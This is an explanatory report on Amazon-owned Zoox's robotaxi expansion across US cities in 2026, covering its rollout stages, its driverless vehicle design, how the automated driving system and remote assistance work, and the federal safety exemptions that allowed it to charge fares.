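# Zoox's robotaxi expansion in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami

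## What Zoox is and what Amazon announced in March 2026

Zoox, an American subsidiary of Amazon, builds and operates robotaxis, which are cars that carry passengers for hire without a human driver. Most robotaxi companies add sensors and computers to ordinary passenger cars, as does Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet and runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Zoox designed its vehicle from scratch, without a steering wheel, pedals or a driver's seat. On 24 March 2026, the company announced that this vehicle would cover more of Las Vegas and San Francisco, where it already carried passengers, and would start driving in Austin and Miami.

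The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving within set conditions. The operating area is the streets and conditions, including weather and speed, in which the vehicle is designed and allowed to drive. Zoox calls the boundary of this area on a map a geofence. A larger geofence gives riders more places to go, but it does not mean that the cars can handle heavier rain or faster roads than before.

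Zoox puts its ADS into two different vehicles. A new city first gets the test fleet of Toyota Highlander SUVs, which are retrofitted with Zoox's sensors and software and, as Smart Cities Dive reported, have a human driver on board. The purpose-built robotaxi comes later. Bloomberg News' *Zoox Plans to Expand Robotaxi Rides to Austin, Miami* (2026) likened it to an airport shuttle, with four inward-facing seats and no driver controls. A report that Zoox has "arrived" in a city could therefore refer to either vehicle. Electrek's *Zoox expands robotaxi testing to Phoenix and Dallas* noted in March 2026 that most of the company's expansion into other cities relied on the converted SUVs, which Zoox uses for mapping and testing.

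### From start-up to Amazon subsidiary

Zoox started in 2014, and Amazon agreed to buy it on 26 June 2020. Nellis and Lee, citing deal documents, reported for Reuters that Zoox was spending more than $30 million a month in early 2020 and expected to run out of cash by July. Cruise, a rival backed by General Motors, had offered $1.05 billion, but Zoox did not respond.

Amazon did not give a price in its statement. The Information and the Financial Times reported more than $1.2 billion, a figure repeated in Chain Store Age's *Amazon to buy self-driving vehicle startup for reported $1.2 billion-plus*. The deal documents list $1.3 billion in cash, which is better supported and consistent with the earlier figure. Amazon paid about two-fifths of Zoox's 2018 valuation, which the data firm PitchBook put at $3.2 billion.

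Zoox's staff were a large part of what Amazon was buying. Amazon planned at least $100 million in stock awards to keep Zoox's more than 900 employees, according to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2020), and it could cancel the deal if large numbers of them turned down its job offers. Amazon kept Zoox as a standalone business under chief executive Aicha Evans and co-founder and chief technology officer Jesse Levinson, who both still held those posts in March 2026.

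Zoox opened to the public five years later, on 10 September 2025, with free rides in Las Vegas that ran only between certain approved stops (Mathews, 2025, *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas*). In San Francisco, the first members of the public came off a waitlist on 18 November (The Robot Report, 2025, *Zoox offers its first public autonomous rides in San Francisco*). They rode under a programme called Zoox Explorers, which gives selected people free early rides in return for feedback. How soon a person's turn comes depends on their location and on how quickly Zoox adds vehicles (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Amazon’s Zoox Launches Robotaxi Rides in San Francisco*). Zoox charged nothing in either city because its federal permission at the time did not allow fares.

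### The announcement of 24 March 2026

Zoox called the March package its "most important service expansion yet" in a press release that CleanTechnica's *Zoox Hits Big Milestone* (2026) reprinted in full. The release mixes steps already taken, steps about to start and hopes for later in the year, sometimes within one paragraph.

In Las Vegas, Zoox had more than doubled the number of places its cars serve, adding the Las Vegas Convention Center and most of the major hotels along the Strip. This was the only change of territory that Zoox described as already made, though it wrote that the public would have access "soon". Limited service to big events at Sphere and T-Mobile Arena would begin with Zoox employees and open to the public later in the spring.

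Passenger service at the city's airport, Harry Reid International, was further off, and Zoox gave no date for it. The retrofitted fleet had been testing there since the spring of 2025, and the purpose-built robotaxi would soon start driving there too, "in preparation for future service". Bloomberg News listed airport service among the destinations Zoox planned to add, which makes it sound more settled than it was. The airport is commercially attractive because nearly 55 million passengers used it in 2025.

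The largest geographic change was in San Francisco, where the geofence would quadruple starting that spring. According to Bloomberg News, the service had previously covered three districts in the southeast. The new area would cover much of the city's eastern half, including Chinatown, North Beach, Pacific Heights, the Marina and the Embarcadero. Zoox argued that it was going where most ride-hailing trips happen, while many competitors had begun in more residential areas. For the time being, only Explorers, who ride by invitation, could use the added streets. Bloomberg News also reported that Zoox planned to serve the entire city by the end of the year, a target that is not in the press release.

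In Austin and Miami, where the retrofitted fleet had been testing since mid-2024, Zoox would begin driving its purpose-built vehicle in a small part of each city. The only passengers at first would be employees, their families and their friends. Evans expected the Austin vehicles by the end of March. A waitlist would open in Austin soon, and Explorers would ride in both cities later in 2026. Sriram and Roy (2026) overstated this plan in *Zoox to Widen Robotaxi Footprint With San Francisco, Vegas Expansion*, writing that service would gradually open "to the public" later in the year. Zoox had offered only the Explorers programme, in which it chooses who rides.

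The remaining items were app and cabin features: more precise arrival times, trip estimates before booking, lights and sounds to help riders find their car in a crowd, and Bluetooth audio.

The extra Las Vegas stops came closest to a launch. The larger San Francisco area and the event service were launches planned for a particular season, one for a selected group and the other for employees first. Austin, Miami and the airport were tests, and Zoox itself used the word "testing" for its upcoming work in the two new cities. Zoox also intended to open the service to Explorers in Austin and Miami, carry passengers at the airport and cover the whole of San Francisco. Its deal with Uber, announced separately earlier in the month, was also a plan for later service. Electrek's *Zoox expands current service area* (2026) reported that Uber's app would offer Zoox's vehicles in Las Vegas in 2026 and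 in Los Angeles in 2027.

Zoox reported that day that its purpose-built vehicle had driven nearly 2 million autonomous miles, that the company had served more than 350,000 riders, and that more than 500,000 people were on its waitlist. All three figures are the company's own counts. Dividing miles by riders does not give the length of a typical trip, because Zoox did not separate miles with passengers from miles without, and because several riders can share one trip in the four-seat vehicle.

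The trend is also hard to read. Two weeks earlier, Electrek reported Zoox's figures for late 2025 as over 1 million miles and more than 300,000 riders. Taken at face value, the mileage nearly doubled over the winter while the number of riders grew by about a sixth. That would fit a fleet that spent much of its time learning new streets, but the figures are rounded minimums, and the two counts may not date from the same day.

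The waitlist shows that people are curious about a free ride, but not what they would pay. Evans told Bloomberg News that the expansions would bring the fleet to about 100 vehicles, which means the waitlist had about 5,000 names per vehicle.

### How a city gets from mapping to fares

Zoox follows roughly the same sequence in every city. It talks to local and state officials before any vehicle moves, according to a company statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive. Human drivers then take the SUVs out to map the streets. In Zoox's view, traffic rules vary little from place to place, but driving conditions, roadworks and city events do vary, and it wants to learn about them first.

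After mapping, the ADS drives the same SUVs with a safety driver behind the wheel, ready to take over. The purpose-built vehicle comes next. This is the largest step, because the vehicle has no steering wheel and nobody on board can take over. Employees and their families and friends ride first, followed by Explorers, then anyone who downloads the app, and finally paying customers.

Zoox needs regulators' approval to take that final step. It did so in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026, and Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that federal regulators had granted the necessary exemption the week before.

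Zoox can be at different stages of the sequence in different parts of the same city. In March 2026, it offered public rides on the Strip in Las Vegas, was about to begin employee rides at the event venues, and was testing vehicles at the airport, so a single label such as "launched" doesn't describe the whole city.

Atlanta is an example of the middle stages. Zoox had been testing there since the spring of 2025, and CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* (2026) reported on 13 November 2026 that the purpose-built vehicle was on the streets, starting around Atlantic Station and Home Park in the northwest of the city. Employees, families and friends would ride first, and Explorers would follow in 2027. *Zoox Begins Tests in Atlanta* (Herger, 2026) counted Atlanta as the fifth city to see the new vehicle, and listed Las Vegas as in commercial operation,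 San Francisco as open to early riders, and Austin and Miami as still testing. Later that month the vehicle appeared in Santa Monica, next to Los Angeles, where employees would again ride first and a public waitlist would follow, according to *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026).

Zoox was at an earlier stage in Dallas and Phoenix, which it had added on 9 March 2026, two weeks before the main announcement. Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox to Launch Command Hub in Arizona, Expand Testing* (2026) reported that Zoox planned to send a small number of retrofitted SUVs to each city, first for manual mapping and then for testing with a safety driver. Evans has said that Zoox considers ride-hailing demand, weather, the regulatory climate and whether the business could be viable when it picks a city. Zoox stressed the value of testing in heat and dust and on high-speed roads in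 Phoenix, and in varied weather and on a complicated road network in Dallas. It also planned a remote-assistance centre in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, where staff would advise a vehicle when its software cannot determine how to proceed, but would not steer it directly.

Zoox added Houston and San Diego to its autonomous testing program at the start of September. According to Awan (2026), in *Houston and San Diego added to Zoox autonomous testing program*, Zoox chose Houston for its awkward service roads and merges and its streets that flood. It chose San Diego for its sea fog, which is a hard test for sensors, and its dependence on highways, where Zoox hopes to operate in future. Axios (2026) lists Downtown, the Galleria area and the Texas Medical Center among the first Houston districts.

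Leggett (2026), in *Zoox takes robotaxi services to more US cities*, put the total at twelve US locations. The starting dates for the oldest locations come from a 2024 Zoox statement in Silicon UK's *Amazon’s Zoox Begins Testing In Austin, Miami*. The status of all twelve at the end of November 2026 was as follows:

| Location | Testing began | Furthest stage reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 2019 | Public rides with fares | Silicon UK; Axios |
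| San Francisco Bay Area | 2018 | Explorers | Silicon UK; Herger |
| Austin, Miami | 2024 | Purpose-built vehicle, in testing | CleanTechnica; Herger |
| Atlanta | Spring 2025 | Purpose-built vehicle, employees and their circle first | CBS News |
| Los Angeles | Before March 2026 | Purpose-built vehicle in Santa Monica, employees first | Electrek; Hall |
| Seattle | 2021 | Retrofitted test fleet | Silicon UK; Electrek |
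| Washington, D.C. | Before March 2026 | Retrofitted test fleet | Electrek |
| Dallas, Phoenix | Announced March 2026 | Retrofitted test fleet, mapping first | Electrek |
| Houston, San Diego | Announced September 2026 | Retrofitted test fleet, mapping first | Awan |

A person with no connection to Zoox and no invitation could ride in one of the twelve. The early stages seem to be getting shorter. Zoox tested for six years in Las Vegas and seven in San Francisco before it carried members of the public, while its purpose-built vehicle reached Atlanta after only about a year and a half. This comparison exaggerates the difference, partly because Zoox was still developing the vehicle for much of the earlier period, and partly because employee rides come well before public ones. At Atlanta's pace, the vehicle would reach Dallas and Phoenix in the autumn of 2027 and Houston and San Diego the following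 spring. Those dates are extrapolated from only one city, and when Zoox announced its move into Houston, it did not say when its robotaxis there would begin accepting rides.

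## How the vehicle is built and how it drives

According to Shepardson (2026), Zoox unveiled its purpose-built robotaxi in December 2020, nearly five years before the public could ride in it, and the vehicle has a top speed of 75 miles per hour (mph). The electric vehicle is box-shaped, with two identical ends. Dallas Innovates' *Amazon’s Zoox Is Expanding Its Robotaxi Program to Dallas* says it is a foot shorter than a Mini Cooper. It seats four passengers facing each other, and its sliding doors resemble those of a subway train, according to Talk1370, an Austin radio station. The vehicle is heavy for its length, and Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), which classes it as a sedan, lists a maximum loaded weight of 3,000 kg.

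Co-founder Jesse Levinson told Fortune (2025) that Zoox never designed the vehicle to have a driver, which sets it apart from Waymo's cars and even Tesla's planned robotaxi, the Cybercab. That decision explains most of the vehicle's odd features and most of its costs.

### What the design gains and what it costs

Unlike a converted car, Zoox's robotaxi has no driver's seat, steering wheel or pedals, so the whole cabin is free for passengers. However, two of the four passengers ride backwards. Passengers cannot be sure of facing forward whichever bench they choose, because the direction of travel can change during a trip (Zoox, *Rider Manual*, 2025).

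Facing seats also complicate crash protection. The cabin has no steering wheel or dashboard to hold an airbag, and any seat may be facing forwards or backwards in a crash. Zoox therefore put the frontal airbags in the ceiling, and they drop down in front of each seat. The ceiling also holds two horseshoe-shaped airbags, one for each direction of travel. These protect people in a side crash, help to keep them inside if the vehicle rolls over, and give the frontal airbags a surface to press against. Another airbag inside each seat cushion lifts the cushion's front edge to keep the passenger from sliding. It inflates only in a high-speed frontal collision, and only in seats facing forwards.

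The identical ends let the vehicle leave a dead end or a blocked street without turning round, which a converted car can do only by reversing. But each end has to work as a front, and people outside have to learn how to tell which end is leading, which they don't with a converted car. Zoox uses reflectors that change colour with the direction of travel, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

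The vehicle needs doors on both sides because it can drive with either end in front, so the kerb can be on either side. On a street, only the kerbside doors open, which stops passengers from stepping out into traffic.

Zoox has had little use for the vehicle's top speed so far. When NHTSA (2025), the federal vehicle safety regulator, allowed Zoox to run a free demonstration service, it restricted the vehicles to streets with posted limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City, where Zoox has its headquarters, and 45 mph in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. The highest of these limits is three-fifths of the vehicle's top speed. The extra speed would be useful on highways, where Zoox hopes to operate.

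Of Zoox's design choices, leaving out human controls creates the biggest regulatory obstacle. US law lets a company deploy a fully self-driving car without NHTSA's approval if the car has the required human controls, as Shepardson noted. Zoox's converted Toyota Highlanders meet every federal safety standard, according to its *Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), a guide for police and other emergency crews. The purpose-built vehicle does not meet parts of eight of those standards. For example, it has no brake pedal because Zoox designed it never to have a human driver, according to NHTSA's summary in the Federal Register, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026).

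The purpose-built vehicle is also harder to move if it breaks down in the road, because nobody can drive it from inside. In a Highlander, the safety operator can press a red button on the dashboard to return the car to ordinary driving, then drive it away. During the demonstration, NHTSA required Zoox to have staff available to go to any vehicle at any time, equipped to take control of it from outside and move it to safety. A converted car without a safety operator may also need a recovery crew, but a crew member can get in and drive it.

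Zoox argues that owning its whole fleet makes up for some of this. It sells no vehicles to outsiders, so it can inspect, repair or withdraw them itself. A company that converts cars can also own its fleet, so the advantage comes more from the business model than from the design.

### The June 2026 version

In June 2026 Zoox showed a revised "production-intent" vehicle, the version it plans to build in volume. Outside, Zoox moved the colour-changing reflectors to make them easier to see and added a speaker and microphone at the door so support staff can talk with passengers, other road users and emergency crews. Inside, pale green seats and grey trim replace a darker colour scheme, partly because forgotten phones and bags are easier to spot against them, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Unveils Its Production-Intent Robotaxi, Arrives Later This Year*. The seats and headrests have more padding,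 the cup holders are larger, the touchscreen is more vivid, and ridges on the wireless charger keep a phone in place. Zoox also worked on making the interior more durable.

TNW (2026) called the redesign incremental, which is fair because the changes are to padding, trim, audio and reflectors. The door audio is probably the most useful change for safety, since police officers and firefighters have no driver to speak to.

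Reports conflict on when the new version joined the fleet. Quartz (2026) reported that Zoox planned to add it before the end of 2026, but The Robot Report wrote that the newest generation "was released to the field" in late June. Carscoops reported that same month that production at the factory in Hayward, California, had not yet started, so the phrase may refer to the unveiling or to a few early vehicles. Zoox's own date is more plausible, so the new version had probably not entered regular service by the end of June.

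### A ride from request to drop-off

A passenger requests a ride in the app, which estimates the wait and assigns a vehicle when one is free. When Zoox published its rider manual in September 2025, passengers in Las Vegas could also arrange a trip with staff at the pickup point. The passenger waits there until the vehicle has stopped completely, the previous riders have got out and the doors have closed. Under NHTSA's conditions for the demonstration service, children under eight could not ride, and older children needed an adult with them. A folding wheelchair or a walker goes on the floor, where it may take the space of a fourth passenger.

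Each seat has its own touchscreen, charging pad and cup holder, and a weight sensor that helps tell an adult from a bag. Passengers tap a button to start, but the vehicle doesn't move until everyone has buckled up. If someone unbuckles during the ride, Zoox's support staff get an alert, remind the passenger to buckle up, and may end the ride. A camera records the cabin throughout, and staff can watch and listen live when they need to.

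A passenger who wants to get out early can press "Pull Over" on the touchscreen. Support staff confirm the request over the speaker, and the vehicle stops at the next safe place, which may not be close. A button in the ceiling calls Zoox, not the emergency services. On arrival, the passenger uses the screen to open the kerbside doors, which close by themselves. If the screen fails and nobody at Zoox answers, a mechanical handle opens the doors.

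The ADS drives the vehicle from the time the rider presses the start button until the drop-off. Zoox (2021) divides this work into perceiving the surroundings, predicting what other road users will do, planning a path and controlling the vehicle. The ADS repeats these steps continuously because a safe plan may become unsafe a second later.

The vehicle perceives its surroundings through sensors in pods at the four corners of its body. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a live three-dimensional picture. A pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has bounced off something 30 metres away. Radar does the same with radio waves, and it also directly measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. Cameras capture details that lidar and radar can't, such as the colour of a traffic light or the wording of a sign. Thermal cameras pick up body heat, which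 helps to find pedestrians in the dark, and microphones can detect a siren before the ambulance is in view.

The overlap between sensors matters more than any single sensor because their weaknesses differ. Low sun can blind a camera but does not affect radar, while lidar traces an object's shape in more detail than radar. In thick fog or heavy rain, several sensors perform worse at the same time, and the road may also be slippery. NHTSA barred the demonstration vehicles from driving in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke, on flooded or icy roads, and in steady winds or repeated gusts above 25 mph.

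The ADS also has to locate the vehicle. Satellite positioning can be several metres out between tall buildings, enough to put a car in the wrong lane. Robotaxis generally correct this by matching what their sensors detect, such as kerbs, walls and poles, against a detailed map made beforehand. Zoox therefore uses its Highlanders to map a city before the purpose-built vehicle arrives. The map also shows where the lanes normally run, so the ADS can use live sensor data to detect what has changed since.

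Prediction is harder, because the sensors cannot measure intentions. A cyclist approaching a parked van will probably steer around it, but may stop. The ADS has to allow for both, and for the chance that the van's door opens. It then chooses a path and speed that leave room for the likely outcomes and some of the unlikely ones. The vehicle takes risks if the ADS allows for too few outcomes, and can get stuck at busy crossings if it allows for too many.

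Finally, the ADS turns the path into commands to the steering, motors and brakes. Under the demonstration permission, Zoox had to report to NHTSA any braking harder than 0.5 g, which is half the acceleration of a falling object, or a lower figure if the vehicle's own limits required it. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a vehicle braking at 0.5 g needs about 13 metres to stop from 25 mph, about 41 metres from 45 mph and about 115 metres from 75 mph. The sensors would therefore have to detect a hazard almost three times as far away on a fast highway as on the fastest streets covered by the Las Vegas permission.

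### When something breaks

If something goes wrong in a Highlander, such as the software freezing or a brake failing, the safety operator can steer, press the pedal and look for somewhere to stop. A vehicle without an operator needs enough equipment still working after a failure to reach safety by itself. Engineers call this safe state a minimal risk condition, which usually means the vehicle has pulled over and stopped.

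Zoox wrote in its 2021 safety report that it aimed to build a vehicle that no single fault could make unsafe. EVMagz reported that the vehicle has duplicate steering, braking, power, sensor and connectivity systems. If one of its two batteries or a power converter fails, the vehicle can still pull over, switch on its hazard lights and open its doors. The brakes use more than one technology, so a weakness in one type may not disable the others.

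Duplication works well against random faults. Suppose each of two braking systems fails in one hour out of every 100,000. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. That calculation does not hold if both systems share a cause of failure, such as a flooded connector or a bad software update. A second set of brakes also does not help if the ADS fails to recognise that it should brake. Zoox's vehicles have had trouble in smoke and at junctions because of problems with perception and judgement, which duplicate hardware does not fix.

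Zoox tries to capture both kinds of risk in a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its operating area. Zoox (2026) says its target is to be significantly safer than a human driver. Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of this work, described the method in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). The company adds up its estimates of the risk from the hardware, the driving software and fleet operations, then compares the total with public data on US crashes and deaths. The estimates come from simulation, closed-course tests and driving on real roads.

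Adding up the risks is sensible because the total counts weak software or a badly run control room even when the brakes are excellent. But the total is a projection. Hommes said that Zoox had to use an analytical approach based on simulation and data "rather than just driving a lot of miles". A simulator can test a rare emergency thousands of times, but only if somebody has thought to include it and has modelled the people in it realistically.

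### What remote staff can and cannot do

Sometimes the software cannot handle a situation even though no part has broken. In these cases Zoox uses remote assistance, which it calls TeleGuidance, provided by staff it calls tacticians. Zoox's general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko (2026), explained the arrangement in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven self-driving companies about remote assistance.

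A session starts when the ADS requests more information about a situation. The tactician can see and hear what the sensors are picking up, along with the vehicle's planned next move, and may assess the scene or suggest a path. NextDraft's *Me and My RC* quotes a New York Times description in which an alert appears at the side of a technician's screen when a vehicle meets an unfamiliar construction zone, and the technician draws a line with the mouse to show a way around it. The ADS then checks the suggestion against its own sensors and determines whether and how to follow it.

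Tacticians cannot steer, accelerate or brake the vehicle directly. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Zoox has a narrow exception, which it calls "Rovebot operation". Under the demonstration exemption, NHTSA permitted remote driving only to recover or reposition a vehicle, or for other short tasks in the field.

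NHTSA allowed the demonstration vehicles to run only while a trained remote assistant was on duty, attentive and ready at all times to make any of them stop, stay stopped or pull over. Nalevanko's statement that tacticians are not "in the loop" until a request arrives leaves out this part of their job. Commanding a vehicle to stop is very different from steering it, but it is a safety function that does not depend on the vehicle first recognising that something is wrong.

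If the connection fails, the ADS keeps driving and can pull over without help, according to Nalevanko. A late message should not cause a collision, because the tactician does not control the brakes. Zoox gave Markey's office a worst-case delay of 333 milliseconds, during which a vehicle moves almost 4 metres at 25 mph and nearly 7 metres at 45 mph. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledged that nobody has set an equivalent limit for remote advice. A person needs much longer than these delays to understand the scene. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the average wait for an answer was "a matter of seconds".

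If the connection is lost, the tactician can no longer order a stop, and the vehicle has to find a safe place by itself, perhaps in the situation that prompted the request. NHTSA wanted a monthly report of every loss longer than 15 seconds. Zoox also has to plan for many requests arriving at once. It runs several centres in the United States, and if staff are overstretched it can move sessions between them, bring in more tacticians or take vehicles out of service. The new centre in Scottsdale combines this work with fleet operations and rider support, EVMagz reported.

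None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its staff step in. Without that figure, outsiders cannot judge whether a tactician helps once a week or several times on every trip. NHTSA is better able to judge this for Zoox, because the demonstration exemption required the company to report each unplanned input from staff monthly. A low number would not prove the driving is safe, since a vehicle can make a mistake without requesting help.

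Critics also doubt the claim that the software will filter out bad advice. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that companies say their remote staff only give hints because they want to avoid accountability for removing safety drivers too early. Markey's office pointed to a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. Waymo, like Zoox, had said that its software can reject unsafe suggestions.

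This case exposes a weakness in the arrangement, although it involved a different company's software and a single case does not show how often the filter fails. The ADS sends a request when it cannot interpret a scene with enough confidence, so it may be poorly equipped to check the answer. It can still reject a path that runs into a lorry, because lidar will detect the lorry, but it may accept an illegal path if nothing is in the way.

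### A blocked lane with a worker waving traffic through

Suppose a Zoox vehicle in San Francisco comes to a row of cones across its lane, and a road worker is waving cars into the oncoming lane. Zoox keeps the details of its software confidential, but the steps it has described imply that the vehicle would respond roughly as follows.

Lidar detects the cones and the outline of a person. The cameras add the worker's bright vest and moving arm, and radar measures the speed of an oncoming van. The map shows an open lane where the cones now stand, so the ADS has to rely on the live sensor data rather than the map. The vehicle slows down. The ADS predicts that the worker will probably stay put but might step into the gap, and that the van might stop or keep coming.

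The usual path is blocked, and the only alternative crosses a line that drivers must normally stay behind. The worker's signal makes crossing it acceptable. If the ADS can identify the gesture and determine that it is meant for this vehicle, it can proceed unaided once the van has stopped. Otherwise, the vehicle waits and sends a request.

A tactician looks at the camera images, sees that a worker is letting the vehicle's side through, and draws a path around the cones. The automated driving system (ADS) checks the path for obstacles before the vehicle moves. If a van has started forward in the meantime, the vehicle should stay where it is, even though the tactician has approved the route.

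The situation is harder if the worker raises a hand to stop traffic just after the tactician has answered. Lidar and radar may still show a clear lane, so the ADS would have to interpret the new gesture to reject the outdated advice, even though it sent the request because it had trouble interpreting the previous one. A cautious design would wait and send another request whenever the worker's posture changes, which is safer but holds up the queue.

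If the connection drops before an answer arrives, the cones still block the way ahead, and parked cars may fill the kerb. The vehicle can drive in either direction, so it could back out, but not with a line of traffic behind it. It would probably stay in the lane with its hazard lights on until the connection returned or a Zoox crew arrived. During the demonstration, Zoox had to notify NHTSA within five business days whenever a vehicle was stopped in a travel lane for more than two minutes and could not continue without outside help.

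## The federal exemption that allows fares

Zoox gave the public free rides for eleven months before it could charge fares. Its purpose-built robotaxi does not meet parts of eight Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the federal rules on equipment and performance for new vehicles. Zoox maintained for three years that the vehicle did comply, which NHTSA doubted. They never settled the dispute, but NHTSA exempted Zoox from the rules in question, first for free rides and, from 31 July 2026, for paid ones.

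### Zoox certifies its own vehicle

In the US, the manufacturer decides whether a new car meets federal safety standards and attaches a label that says so. The government does not approve the car before it goes on the road, but NHTSA can investigate afterwards. Zoox certified its vehicle this way on 30 June 2022, although the vehicle had no brake pedal, mirrors or windscreen wipers.

Zoox could have asked for an exemption, but General Motors' experience was discouraging. GM asked NHTSA in 2018 for permission to deploy up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels or brake pedals, and withdrew the request two years later, as Shepardson recounts. It applied again in 2022 and withdrew that petition too, in October 2024.

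In September 2022 NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain its certification. Zoox (2022) replied that federal law defines a safety standard as a minimum level of performance, so a standard should not dictate a particular design. On this view, a braking rule exists to ensure that the car can stop, whether or not it has a pedal. Zoox also had precedents, including NHTSA's 1999 approval of a hybrid car whose engine restarted by itself, which conflicted with the literal text of one standard. In 2016 NHTSA also accepted that a vehicle could "depress" its own brake without a driver's foot.

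According to the letter, Zoox had used NHTSA's published test procedures unchanged for twenty standards and with minor adjustments for four. For three more, it had devised its own way of applying the controls and kept the rest of the procedure. It had hired many of the test laboratories that NHTSA uses.

The precedents are good evidence that NHTSA can interpret its rules flexibly, but in both cases the agency made the interpretation, while Zoox certified its vehicle based on its own. The tests don't make up for the lack of an NHTSA interpretation. They can show that the brakes stop the vehicle, but if the standard requires a foot control, a vehicle without one still fails.

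NHTSA opened a formal investigation on 3 March 2023. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), the opening record, investigators would examine how far Zoox had relied on its own test procedures and its own decisions that some standards did not apply.

### The inspection and the demonstration exemption

In 2024, three NHTSA employees went to a Zoox site in Las Vegas with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. Their report that December listed "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. NHTSA did not publish the report, but The Washington Post got a copy from state regulators through a public records request. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the Post's story as *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025).

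Zoox told the newspaper that the missing equipment made sense for a human driver but that its own system did not use it. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, agreed that the findings did not make the vehicle unsafe and said they had no bearing on how well it drove. The safety engineer Philip Koopman was more critical, describing the strategy as "get on the road and ask forgiveness later". By then Zoox had a small pilot fleet in California and Nevada. Wansley could not see how California could let Zoox continue without a federal exemption, because the state requires self-driving cars to meet the federal standards.

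NHTSA had long exempted non-compliant vehicles for research and demonstrations, but only if they were imported, so robotaxis built in California did not qualify. It opened the exemption programme to American-built vehicles on 24 April 2025, and Zoox applied on 5 June.

Zoox conceded little in its application. It maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith, suggested in a footnote that NHTSA could still resolve the matter by interpretation, and said it would keep its robotaxis on the road while it waited for a decision. It also argued that the law on demonstrations did not expressly forbid commercial activity, but offered not to collect fares.

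NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption on 4 August 2025 and closed the investigation the same day. By then the case covered 64 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles met the federal standards, and it had already taken some 2023 models off public roads. NHTSA closed the case because Zoox now had an exemption, without finally ruling on the certification. Koopman's description therefore fits the outcome fairly well, though the outcome also left Zoox unable to charge fares.

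In its permission letter, NHTSA (2025) applied the fare ban to subscriptions as well as single rides. At first Zoox could operate no more than 50 of the vehicles at once. To have that limit lifted, it had to report on a full month of driving, submit further data and meet NHTSA to discuss them. Signs inside and outside each vehicle had to warn riders that it was exempt from some safety standards. The permission ran for one year, to 4 August 2026.

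### The application to charge

Zoox applied for a second exemption on 22 August 2025, eighteen days after receiving the first, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*. This time it applied under 49 CFR Part 555, which allows NHTSA to let a manufacturer deploy a limited number of non-compliant vehicles commercially.

NHTSA announced the application in September but waited to ask for comments until it had more information about the vehicle, the ADS and the operation. Zoox answered the agency's questions in January 2026. The public could comment from 11 March to 10 April, and NHTSA received 120 comments. It announced its approval on 30 July. The process took a little over eleven months, compared with two months for the demonstration exemption.

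The law gives four possible grounds for a Part 555 exemption, which NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) sets out:

- compliance would cause a manufacturer substantial economic hardship, although it has tried in good faith to comply;
- the exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires;
- the exemption would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without lowering its safety unreasonably;
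- compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of compliant vehicles.

Zoox relied on the last of these grounds. Because its vehicle is electric, it might have tried the low-emission ground, which has a weaker safety test. As an Amazon subsidiary, it would probably have found hardship difficult to prove.

The test Zoox chose is based on overall safety, so a vehicle can fall short of one standard and make up for it elsewhere. NHTSA therefore did not have to find an exact equivalent for each missing part. It also had to find that the exemption was consistent with the public interest and the aims of the safety law.

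### The eight standards

NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicle from only some requirements in each standard. Zoox's brakes, for example, still have to meet the parts of FMVSS 135 that the exemption does not cover. The table compares the usual requirements with Zoox's design. Its list of missing items comes mainly from the 2024 inspection that The Philadelphia Inquirer described. The last column lists the arrangements that NHTSA accepted as part of judging the vehicle as a whole.

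| Standard | Usual requirement | What Zoox's vehicle lacks | What it has instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 103 | A system to defrost and defog the windscreen | The system | Sensors that do not look through the windscreen |
| FMVSS 104 | Powered wipers and a washer | Wipers | The same sensors, and a ban on driving in bad weather |
| FMVSS 108 | Lamps, reflectors and their controls, including a turn signal that cancels as the steering wheel turns back | A steering wheel to cancel the signal | Signals under the control of the ADS |
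| FMVSS 111 | Mirrors and a rear camera image for the driver | Mirrors | Cameras, lidar and radar covering every side |
| FMVSS 135 | Brakes that a driver applies by foot | A brake pedal | Brakes under the control of the ADS |
| FMVSS 201 | Interior surfaces that soften an impact, including padded sun visors | Probably the sun visors | A cabin with no driver to shade |
| FMVSS 205 | Particular types of glass for each window | The required type of windscreen glass | The vehicle's protection as a whole |
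| FMVSS 208 | Seat belts, airbags and warning labels | Probably the airbag label in its usual place | Zoox's own airbag label |

Zoox needed the exemption because some federal safety rules mention a particular control, such as the brake pedal, or are written for somebody in the front seat who needs a clear view. Contrary to many headlines, the missing steering wheel was not the reason, since NHTSA amended its crash-protection rules in 2022 to allow vehicles without one. The remaining rules can be very specific. That same year, NHTSA asked Zoox whether its turn signal cancelled when the steering wheel turned, although the vehicle has no steering wheel.

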